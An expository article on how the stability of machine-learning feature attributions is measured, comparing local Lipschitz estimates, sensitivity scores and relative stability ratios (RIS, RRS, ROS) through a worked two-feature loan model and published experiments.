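# Lipschitz-style stability measures for explanations, and how to tell a stable attribution from an uninformative one

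## What a feature attribution is and why people want it to be stable

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model with a list of numbers, one per input feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed to the output. People use attributions to check the predictions of models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks. Dozens of methods, called explainers, produce attributions, and two explainers often give different ones for the same prediction. Researchers don't have correct attributions to compare these with, so they judge explainers by properties that a good one ought to have. One of the most popular is stability, which means that a small change in the input should change the attribution only a little. Researchers usually measure stability by dividing the change in the attribution by the change in something else, most often the input, and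 they count a low ratio as good.

Attributions can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. The attribution for one message put much of the weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

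### A loan model with two features

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. It typically computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. When there are only two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the class. Explainers usually work on the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does so throughout its survey of the field. This matters because the logit can change a lot without changing the decision, while a tiny change can reverse the decision when the logit is close to zero.

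A toy example is enough to work through most of what follows. A lender scores applicants with the logit

h = x1² − x2

where x1 is income and x2 is debt, both in scaled units, and approves the loan if h is above 0. Applicant a has income 1 and debt 0.5, so h = 0.5 and the loan goes through. Applicant b earns slightly more, 1.1, with the same debt, and gets h = 0.71. Applicant c has the same income as a but a debt of 1.2, which gives h = −0.2 and a refusal.

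### Five explainers

The simplest explainer is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each feature increases slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map which pixels of an image mattered to a class score, which takes a single backward pass through the network. For the loan model, the gradient is (2·x1, −1). At the point a, it is (2, −1), so a small rise in income raises the logit about twice as much as an equal rise in debt lowers it.

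Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a one-feature model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that feature is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say) and follows a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies each entry by the distance that feature travelled:

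IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The entries then add up to h(x) − h(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in h. For the loan model with a baseline of zero income and zero debt, the average income slope along the line is x1, and multiplying it by the distance x1 gives an income entry of x1². The debt entry is −x2. The two entries sum to h(x) because h is 0 at the baseline.

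*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness as what gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. At a, income adds 1 to the logit and debt subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.5. The gradient's entries at the same point sum to 1, not to the logit. Completeness still leaves the baseline to be chosen. For the model x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second feature. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

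SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because the gradients of image networks can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. On the loan model, the averaged gradient is still (2·x1, −1), because the gradient is a straight-line function of income and the noise averages out.

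LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a black box. It switches features on and off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to samples closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages those shifts over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, require the entries to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average prediction. They call this property local accuracy. It is the same as completeness, except that the average prediction replaces the output at a single baseline.

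If "off" means zero and LIME has no complexity penalty, then LIME and SHAP both return (x1², −x2) for the loan model, the same as integrated gradients. The three methods agree because income and debt do not interact in h. When features interact, the methods can give different attributions.

| Applicant | Income, debt | h | Decision | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
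| a | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | approve | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| b | 1.1, 0.5 | 0.71 | approve | (2.2, −1) | (1.21, −0.5) |
| c | 1, 1.2 | −0.2 | refuse | (2, −1) | (1, −1.2) |

Neither attribution column is a mistake. One gives rates of change and the other gives amounts contributed.

### Lipschitz continuity, and why only a local version will do

A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

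‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. For a function of one variable, the condition means that a straight line between any two points on its graph is never steeper than L. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. Here g is the explainer, which maps an input to an attribution, and a small L guarantees that nearby inputs get nearby attributions.

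Requiring the bound to hold for every pair of inputs is strict. In the loan model, the integrated gradients attribution for income is x1². It rises by 2.1 per unit of income between incomes of 1 and 1.1, and by 20.1 per unit between 10 and 10.1. This rate keeps growing with income, so no single L works for all incomes, even though nothing is wrong with the attribution.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) had a more basic objection to the global definition. They saw no reason to expect very distant inputs to have similar explanations, so they used a local version. Around each input x0, there must be some radius within which the inequality holds, and both the radius and L may differ from one x0 to the next.

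### The case for stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. First, an explanation that is valid around a point should, almost by definition, stay roughly constant near that point. Second, people use an explanation as a simplified model to predict what would happen if the input were slightly different, and that only works if the explanation holds over a small neighbourhood.

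The loan model illustrates the practical reason. Someone who knows only that h is 0.5 at a, with gradient (2, −1), would predict h = 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.70 for b, close to the true value of 0.71. For an applicant with income 2 and the same debt, the same method predicts 2.5 when the true value is 3.5, because the gradient has changed too much. The prediction for b was accurate because the gradient changed little between a and b, and also because it was correct at a. An explainer that returned the same arbitrary vector for every applicant would be perfectly constant, but the vector wouldn't help anyone predict h.

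Another reason to want stability is how people read explanations. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users who see an explanation for one input tend to assume it covers similar-looking inputs, and may act wrongly if it doesn't. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If a model gives the same diagnosis to two patients with identical symptoms and similar backgrounds, a clinician would expect the same factors to explain both diagnoses.

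Real explainers often don't meet that expectation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that would most alter its gradient attribution. The altered photograph looked almost the same, and the network still classified it as a bull mastiff, with the probability falling only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two attributions were very different.

LIME and the common approximations of SHAP rely on random sampling, so they can return different attributions for the same input on different runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times per input to see how much of the feature ranking stayed the same. On two of their four datasets, SHAP barely varied between runs, while LIME was less consistent. This randomness can also affect measurements of input stability, since some of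 the difference between the attributions for a and b may come from random sampling. From here on, "stability" means stability under changes to the input.

### A sensitive model or a sensitive explanation

When an attribution changes, the cause may be the explainer or it may be the model. Subhash and colleagues separate the two. Model sensitivity is how much the model's output responds to a change in the input, and explanation sensitivity is how much the attribution responds. (Sundararajan and colleagues also have an axiom called "Sensitivity", but it concerns something else: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.)

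The two sensitivities are linked. From a to b, the logit rises by 0.21 and the income entry of the gradient rises from 2 to 2.2. That change in the attribution is correct, because extra income raises the logit more at higher incomes in this model. An explainer that gave b the same gradient as a would be more stable but less accurate.

Khan and colleagues proved a version of the link for SHAP. If a model's output changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between nearby inputs, its SHAP attribution changes by at most 2·√d·L times that distance, where d is the number of features. A smoother model therefore has a tighter limit on how much its explanations can change. The multiplier on L is about 2.8 for two features and about 776 for a 224 by 224 colour image, counting each colour value as a feature, so for large inputs the guarantee still allows attributions to change a great deal.

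An explanation can also be far more sensitive than the model. The output of the one-feature function x + 0.001·sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its gradient, 1 + cos(1000x), can fall from 2 to 0 when x changes by about 0.003. The gradient correctly describes the function at every point, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how x affects the output over any distance they care about. The reverse happens in the loan model between a and c, where the decision flips but the gradient stays the same.

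In discussing their own proposal, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and thought the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to show every influence, including any dependence on background noise. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data would want it to include only what the model uses consistently, and could reasonably ask for it to be more stable than the model.

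Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests of attribution stability largely ignore changes in the model's output. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and raising the limit to 0.06 brought that to 85%. If the attributions differ across those copies, the model is a more likely cause than the explainer. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, mathematically split the change in an attribution into a part that follows the model's response and a part that the explainer's own weighting of features adds.

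Stability is still a selling point. Myana and colleagues report that their explainer is about 47 times more stable on average than the next-best method, but its average lead is 0.44% on tests of whether it ranks the important pixels correctly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a stability score that reaches its maximum of 1 when small random noise in the input leaves the attribution unchanged. An explainer that ignored the input would always score 1, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an attribution is informative.

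## Measuring how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly

To score an explainer's stability at an input x, a researcher runs it on x and on some inputs close to x, and measures how far the attribution moves. The best-known score is the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

L̂(x) = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here g(x) is the attribution at x, and r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The fraction is a stability ratio, and L̂(x) is its largest value in the neighbourhood.

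In the loan model, applicant a has an income of 1 and applicant b has an income of 1.1. Both have a debt of 0.5, so the inputs are 0.1 apart. The gradient changes from (2, −1) to (2.2, −1), a difference of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 2. Integrated gradients changes from (1, −0.5) to (1.21, −0.5), a difference of 0.21, which gives a ratio of 2.1. No other applicant within 0.1 of a produces a higher ratio for either explainer, so 2 and 2.1 are also the local Lipschitz estimates at a.

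Computing such a score requires choosing a neighbourhood, a distance between attributions, a way to search for the worst neighbour, and a way to combine scores across inputs. These choices can change which explainer looks more stable.

### The neighbourhood and its radius

The radius alone accounts for the gap between 2 and 2.1. At a, the gradient's estimate is 2 for every radius r, while the estimate for integrated gradients is 2 + r. The two estimates converge as r shrinks to zero, and at r = 1 they are 2 and 3. Subhash and colleagues note that for a smooth explainer and a very small radius, the estimate approaches the size of the explainer's derivative, so no search is necessary.

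Some measures also restrict which neighbours count. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, keep only neighbours that the model puts in the same class as x. This prevents a changed decision from counting against the explainer, but the score then doesn't measure how the attribution changes when the decision flips. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adapts the rule to attributions that explain how uncertain a model is. Uncertainty is continuous, so there is no class to hold fixed. The procedure instead generates 50 altered copies of each input and keeps those whose uncertainty stays within 0.05 of the original's.

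A ball of radius r makes little sense for categorical features, since nobody can add 0.1 to a type of criminal charge. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a finite-sample version. It has the same formula, but x′ has to come from a dataset X:

L̃(x) = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x in X with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This version needs no search, and every neighbour is a real case. But it is a weaker test, because the worst neighbour may not be in the dataset, and an isolated input may have no neighbours. If the lender's dataset contained only a, b and c, then with a radius of 0.1, input a would have one neighbour, b, while input c would have none and so would get no score.

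According to DFKI, a German AI research centre, published measures of this kind differ mainly in how they define "similar" inputs. Its catalogue includes measures that use a fixed number of nearest neighbours and others that make domain-specific changes to the input. One variant compares the explanations only on unperturbed features, so that the altered features don't add noise.

### The distance between attributions

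Euclidean distance is the usual choice, but it may not match what people see. If users see only the five most important features, a change in which five appear matters more than a change in the size of the scores. Subhash and colleagues list rank correlations, the overlap between the top k features, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two attributions. Income remains the top feature from a to b under both explainers, so a distance that uses only ranks would be zero for both.

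The same attributions can look more or less stable depending on the distance used. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports how attributions to parts of a prompt changed when the prompt was reworded. The top-five overlap averaged 0.86, while the rank correlation averaged 0.69. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, however, recomputed its scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances and got nearly the same ordering of explainers each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. None of those three distances depends only on ranks, so this result doesn't show whether a rank-based distance would have given a similar ordering.

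### Searching for the worst neighbour

The largest ratio a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, at least for an explainer with no randomness. Random sampling is the simplest search, but it works badly when there are many features. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a random perturbation's component along any given direction is typically about 0.3% of the perturbation's length. If an attribution reacts strongly to one pattern of pixel changes, random noise will mostly miss that pattern.

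A better search follows the slope of the ratio towards its maximum. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) does this for networks that produce their own attributions, because those attributions are differentiable. LIME and SHAP attributions aren't differentiable, so the paper uses Bayesian optimisation for them, which fits a statistical model to the ratios seen so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. *SAFARI* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising candidates. It also includes a probabilistic measure alongside this worst-case search.

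Sampling noise can inflate the measured sensitivity of a random explainer to its input. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05. For a neighbour 0.001 away, noise alone would then produce a ratio of explanation change to input change of around 50, and a search for the maximum ratio would tend to select such neighbours. Running the explainer repeatedly on the unperturbed input measures this noise.

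These measures give one number per input, so evaluating an explainer means summarising many of them. The mean of these maxima can depend on a handful of extreme inputs. Agarwal and colleagues compare medians on a logarithmic scale, which limits their influence.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a simpler score, which leaves out the division:

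max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

It is at most r times the local Lipschitz estimate. At a, with r = 0.1, it is 0.2 for the gradient and 0.21 for integrated gradients, exactly at that limit.

Max-sensitivity leaves out the division by input distance, which matters when an attribution jumps. In the one-feature model that Sundararajan and colleagues used, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 when the feature reaches 1. With r = 0.1, the gradient's local Lipschitz estimate is about 20 at an input of 1.05 and about 1,000 at 1.001, because the second input is closer to the jump. Max-sensitivity is 1 at both. It stays finite as long as attributions are bounded, but a low value doesn't rule out a sudden jump. A finite local Lipschitz estimate does rule out a jump at x itself.

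Jumps are common in practice. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so the gradient can jump where two pieces meet. Yeh and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz ratio can then be unbounded. According to Sarpong and Commey, raw gradients in practice fail to meet even the weaker requirement of continuity. Random forests have a similar problem because they average decision trees, so their output changes in steps. For SHAP attributions of random forests, *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (2024) found that the peak nearest to the input often dominated the ratio, especially in forests with many trees.

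Any maximum can depend on one unusual neighbour. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines average sensitivity alongside the maximum:

average sensitivity(x) = the expected value of D(g(x′), g(x)), with x′ drawn at random from a distribution P around x

D is any distance between attributions. Subhash and colleagues add that an average is more practical to estimate than a maximum, because random samples give an unbiased estimate only of the average. But an average can hide a rare nearby input with a completely different attribution, which is what someone trying to manipulate an explanation would look for.

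If P spreads applicants evenly over the disc of radius 0.1 around a, the average sensitivity is about 0.085 for the gradient and 0.103 for integrated gradients. The two explainers differ by about 21%, compared with 5% for max-sensitivity. Most of the random neighbours have a different debt from a, which changes the debt entry of integrated gradients but not the gradient.

### Relative input stability

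Explainers produce numbers on different scales, so comparing raw changes can be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues replaced both changes with percentage changes to get relative input stability, or RIS:

RIS(x) = max ‖(g(x′) − g(x)) / g(x)‖ / max(‖(x′ − x) / x‖, ε), over nearby x′ in the same predicted class

The divisions inside the double bars are entry by entry, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Despite the name, a higher RIS means less stability. The same paper defines RRS and ROS, which divide by the change in a hidden layer and the change in the logits, respectively.

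Income rises by 10% from a to b. The gradient's income entry also rises by 10%, so the gradient has an RIS of 1. The income entry of integrated gradients rises by 21%, so that method has an RIS of 2.1. No other point in the neighbourhood gives either method a higher RIS.

| Score at a, radius 0.1 | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 2 | 2.1 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.21 |
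| Average sensitivity | 0.085 | 0.103 |
| RIS | 1 | 2.1 |

Because RIS uses percentage changes, it doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose the lender records income in units a tenth of the size, so that a has 10 and b has 11, and rescales the model to make the same decisions. Between a and b, the gradient's ratio drops from 2 to 0.02, and the ratio for integrated gradients drops from 2.1 to 0.21, so two nearly equal ratios now differ tenfold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their estimate as unitless, but that is only true if the attributions and the inputs have the same units. RIS is still 1 for the gradient and 2.1 for integrated gradients after the change.

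Percentage changes can also become very large when an attribution entry is close to zero. Suppose the baseline for integrated gradients is a typical applicant with an income of 1 instead of someone with no income. The income entry becomes x1² − 1. For an applicant with an income of 1.01, this is 0.0201, and if income rises by 0.1, it becomes 0.2321. The ordinary ratio is 2.12, much as before, but the RIS ratio is about 107. At an income of exactly 1, the entry is zero and RIS is undefined. The floor ε doesn't help, because it applies only to the denominator of the ratio. Inputs can contain zeros too, such as black pixels. Whoever computes RIS must then drop those entries or replace them with a small number, and this choice may determine the score.

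### The 2018 experiments and what came after

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explainers: LIME, SHAP, the gradient (which they called "saliency"), gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the radius to 0.1 and limited Bayesian optimisation to 200 calls to the explainer for each input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

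On standard tabular datasets, the pair explained random forests using only LIME and SHAP, because the other explainers needed access to the model's internals. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with categorical features, they used the finite-sample version with about 600 test cases. They tested all seven explainers on handwritten digits, where small changes affected LIME the most. For full-size photographs, the search took too much computation to repeat over a dataset, so they tried only a few, including the bull mastiff.

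Overall, explainers that probe the model from outside were less stable than gradient-based ones in these experiments. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP can't explain this, since fewer calls would tend to make them look more stable. Sampling noise might explain part of it. Another likely cause, which the paper mentions, is that LIME explains images in patches, so a small change can alter the scores of large areas at once.

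Later studies don't all rank the methods in the same order. When Yeh and colleagues measured max-sensitivity by random sampling, SHAP was more stable than gradient times input on handwritten digits (0.35 against 0.56) and on small colour photographs (0.93 against 1.15). Their score doesn't divide by distance, and they sampled neighbours instead of searching for the worst one, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. But they do show that whether SHAP is less stable than gradients depends on the measure. Agarwal and colleagues evaluated their relative measures on three tabular datasets, with 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations of each point, and found no explainer completely stable.

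*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* takes an average and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages the distance between the old and new attributions. Calling that average drift Δ, the score is

ERI-S = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The score depends on the amount of noise because the formula doesn't divide by it. For the gradient at a, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per feature gives an ERI-S of 0.98, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.86.

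The accompanying benchmark, ERI-Bench, applies this score and several related ones to brain recordings, movement-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. The related scores cover duplicated features, successive versions of a model and changes over time. On the brain recordings, the drift under noise was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.949 for SHAP, giving ERI-S scores of 0.50 and 0.51. Random attributions had a drift of 7.07, giving a score of 0.12. The benchmark easily separates random attributions from real ones, but on this dataset it barely distinguishes between the real explainers. Small differences in its results also deserve some caution because the table lists a negative drift for SHAP in one test across model versions, and a drift defined as a distance can't be negative.

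Conti and colleagues also use their repeated runs on the same input to measure attribution separability. They first estimate the distribution of each feature's score across the runs. The separability of two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area where their distributions overlap to the total area the distributions cover together. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. If both are bell curves of equal width and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the separability is about 0.81.

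They derive k-stability from this, defined as the largest k for which the top k features are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold. For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input tested on two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs on the other two. A plain gradient gives the same answer every time for the same input, so repeated runs can't show whether it changes between a and b. Separability therefore can't replace a stability ratio, but it helps in interpreting one because it shows how much sampling noise could rearrange a feature ranking.

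### Perturbing text

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so researchers who test explanations of language models either edit the text or add noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) inside the model. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did both in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings, recomputed the attributions several times, and averaged the standard deviation of each token's score. They also rewrote sentences from active to passive voice, matched the words between the two versions, and calculated the rank correlation between their attributions.

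HETA, the paper's own explainer, did best on both tests, but the noise test has two weaknesses. A noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual word, so the result may not carry over to edits a person could make. The formula also doesn't adjust for scale, so halving all of an explainer's scores would halve its measured sensitivity.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, changed the input only by editing the text. They explained text classifications by removing one word at a time and recording how much the model's confidence fell. After each edit, they checked whether the most important word was still the same. The edits were typing errors (swapped or missing letters), synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words, and translation into German and back. They made 64,800 comparisons across three datasets and six models.

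For BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read a whole text at once, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases. For four Qwen and Llama models, which predict text one token at a time, it changed in 12.5%. The type of edit mattered enormously:

| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

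Some of the changes under deletion are unavoidable, because the procedure deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words at random and so would remove the top word itself in up to about 12% of cases. That could account for more than half of the 19.8% for Qwen and Llama, but only a small part of the 83.4% for BERT and RoBERTa.

Changes in the predicted label don't explain the difference between the models. BERT and RoBERTa kept the same label after at least 99% of edits, and the top word still changed in about 47% of those cases. Model size might explain the difference. The Qwen and Llama models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while BERT and RoBERTa had about 0.1 billion, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of design.

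Paraphrases had a larger effect on a score that uses more than the top word. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) computes a stability score from SHAP attributions. For BERT on film-review snippets, paraphrasing lowered the score by about 14%, from 0.1097 to 0.0945.

Random edits show how much an explanation typically changes, but finding the worst edit is a separate problem. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) criticises earlier searches for being greedy, meaning that they take the best-looking edit at each step. Researchers designed them mainly to prove that unstable explanations exist, and they can change far more words than necessary. The paper proposes a genetic algorithm to look for the smallest edit that changes an explanation by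 a given amount.

### Why no value is good in itself

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola declined to name an ideal value for their estimate and used it only to compare explainers. Agarwal and colleagues write that the same ratio should be close to 1. The loan model is evidence against a single ideal value. The correct ratio for its gradient is 2, so an explainer that reported the gradient with a ratio of 1 would be wrong. If the logit were a linear function of income and debt, the correct ratio would be 0. Multiplying the loan model's logit by 5 would raise the ratios to 10 and 10.5 without changing any decisions.

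RIS isn't affected by that multiplication, but it also has no single value that marks a good attribution. An accurate attribution has an RIS of about 2 when a feature's contribution grows with its square, and about 3 when it grows with its cube. ERI-S has a fixed range, but its scores are still hard to compare across datasets. Integrated gradients scores about 0.50 on the brain recordings and 0.99 on small photographs, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* treats drift in images as not directly comparable with drift in tables or time series. A stability score can therefore support little more than a comparison between explainers on the same model and inputs, with the same neighbourhood, distance and search budget.

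## Relating the change in the explanation to the change in the model's output

The ratios so far compare the attribution only with the input. But a model can treat two very close inputs quite differently, and a faithful attribution then has to change. Agarwal and colleagues objected to the local Lipschitz estimate because it assumes that the model behaves the same way on similar inputs, which is true of smooth models but not of many others.

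Checking that the predicted class is still the same doesn't solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small neural network on a toy dataset of points arranged in circles and perturbed one test point. The predicted class was the same for all the perturbed copies, but in the network's hidden layer some of them were far from the original and close to points of the other class. The network was reaching the same answer in a different way, which a good explanation might be expected to show. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the hidden layer or in the logits.

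### RRS and ROS

Relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS) have the same numerator as RIS, the percentage change in the attribution. Only the denominators differ:

RRS(x) = max ‖(g(x′) − g(x)) / g(x)‖ / max(‖(z(x′) − z(x)) / z(x)‖, ε)

ROS(x) = max ‖(g(x′) − g(x)) / g(x)‖ / max(‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, ε)

z(x) is the list of values in a chosen hidden layer, and h(x) is the logit, or the list of logits if there are several classes. ROS uses the plain change in the logits, while RRS uses the percentage change in the hidden layer. As in RIS, division inside the double bars is entry by entry, ε is a floor that replaces any smaller denominator, and a higher value means less stability.

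The maximum again covers only nearby inputs x′ that the model puts in the same class as x, because an attribution usually explains the score of the predicted class. If the class changes, the two attributions explain different scores and aren't directly comparable.

The loan model can be written as a small network whose hidden layer has two units, x1² and x2. From applicant a to applicant b, the first unit rises from 1 to 1.21 and the second stays at 0.5, so the percentage change in the hidden layer has length 0.21. The logit also rises by 0.21. The gradient's income entry rises by 10%, so RRS and ROS are both 0.1 / 0.21 ≈ 0.48 for this pair. For integrated gradients, the income entry rises by 21%, so both ratios are 1.

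ROS needs only the model's outputs, but RRS requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer. Percentage changes are also a problem for RRS when a hidden value is close to zero, because a tiny change in the value is then a huge percentage, which inflates the denominator and makes the explainer look stable. In their neural network, Agarwal and colleagues used the hidden values from before the ReLU step, which can be positive or negative and pass through zero.

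### How the three ratios bound each other

Let L1 be the Lipschitz constant from the input to the hidden layer, and L2 the constant from the hidden layer to the logits. If the floors don't come into play, then

RIS ≤ L1 · (‖x‖ / ‖z(x)‖) · RRS

RRS ≤ L2 · ‖z(x)‖ · ROS

The first bound holds because the hidden layer changes by at most L1 times as much as the input. The attribution's change divided by the hidden layer's change is therefore at least 1/L1 times the attribution's change divided by the input's change. The factor ‖x‖ / ‖z(x)‖ converts absolute changes into relative ones. The second bound follows in the same way, and combining the two gives RIS ≤ L1 · L2 · ‖x‖ · ROS.

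The paper's appendix prints the first conversion factor upside down, as ‖z(x)‖ / ‖x‖, although the line before it implies the version above. Rescaling the hidden layer shows that the printed version is wrong. Dividing every hidden value by 10, and compensating in the next layer, leaves RIS and RRS unchanged but divides both L1 and ‖z(x)‖ by 10, so the printed bound would become a hundred times smaller. The derivation also treats a percentage change as the length of the change divided by the length of the original, whereas the definitions divide entry by entry, so the bounds can fail under the definitions as written.

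With the length-based percentage, the gradient's RIS for a and b is 1.12. The steepest slope of the logit within 0.1 of a is about 2.42 and the length of a is 1.12, so the combined bound is 2.42 × 1.12 × 0.48, or about 1.29. A low ROS therefore guarantees a fairly low RIS when the model is smooth. The reverse isn't true, because an attribution can change little relative to the input and still change a lot relative to an output that barely moved.

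In the paper's check on one of its datasets, using a network with a single hidden layer, the bound on RIS held for all seven explainers and was on average 233% higher than the measured value. Myana and colleagues describe the constants as generally intractable for deep networks.

### The 2022 experiment

Agarwal and colleagues compared the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, LIME, SHAP and a random control, which drew its scores from a normal distribution independently of the model. The datasets covered 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 defendants (COMPAS) and 48,842 people in an income survey (Adult). The researchers trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each dataset. They perturbed each of the 100 test points 50 times with noise of size 0.05.

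SmoothGrad was the most stable on RRS and ROS, outperforming the other explainers by 12.7% on average. It averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same nominal size as the perturbations in the test. Averaging over much the same neighbourhood as the test probably improved its scores.

The paper also reports that the median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every explainer, and concludes that RRS and ROS capture the model's behaviour better. The sizes of the three ratios don't support that conclusion, because their denominators measure different things. The denominator of ROS is in logit units, so whether ROS is higher or lower than RIS depends partly on the scale of the logits.

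The random control tests whether the ratios can be used to detect an attribution that changes for no reason. A constant attribution would have scored zero, the best possible score, on all three ratios, but the experiment did not include one as a control.

### When the output is flat or the logits are large

Suppose applicant d has an income of 1.04 and a debt of 0.5816. Compared with a, the extra income adds 0.0816 to the logit and the extra debt takes 0.0816 away, so h is still exactly 0.5. The integrated gradients attribution correctly changes from (1, −0.5) to (1.0816, −0.5816). But the denominator of ROS is now zero, so the floor takes over:

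| From a to | Change in h | Gradient RRS | Gradient ROS | Integrated gradients RRS | Integrated gradients ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| d, with ε = 0.001 | 0 | 0.22 | 40 | 1 | 182 |
| d, with ε = 0.0001 | 0 | 0.22 | 400 | 1 | 1,825 |

RRS stays moderate because the hidden layer changed, but ROS depends almost entirely on ε, which is there only to prevent division by zero.

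Neighbours like d are not rare, because a smooth logit with two or more input features usually has some direction in which it stays constant. A thorough search for the largest ROS will find such neighbours, while 50 random perturbations may only come near them.

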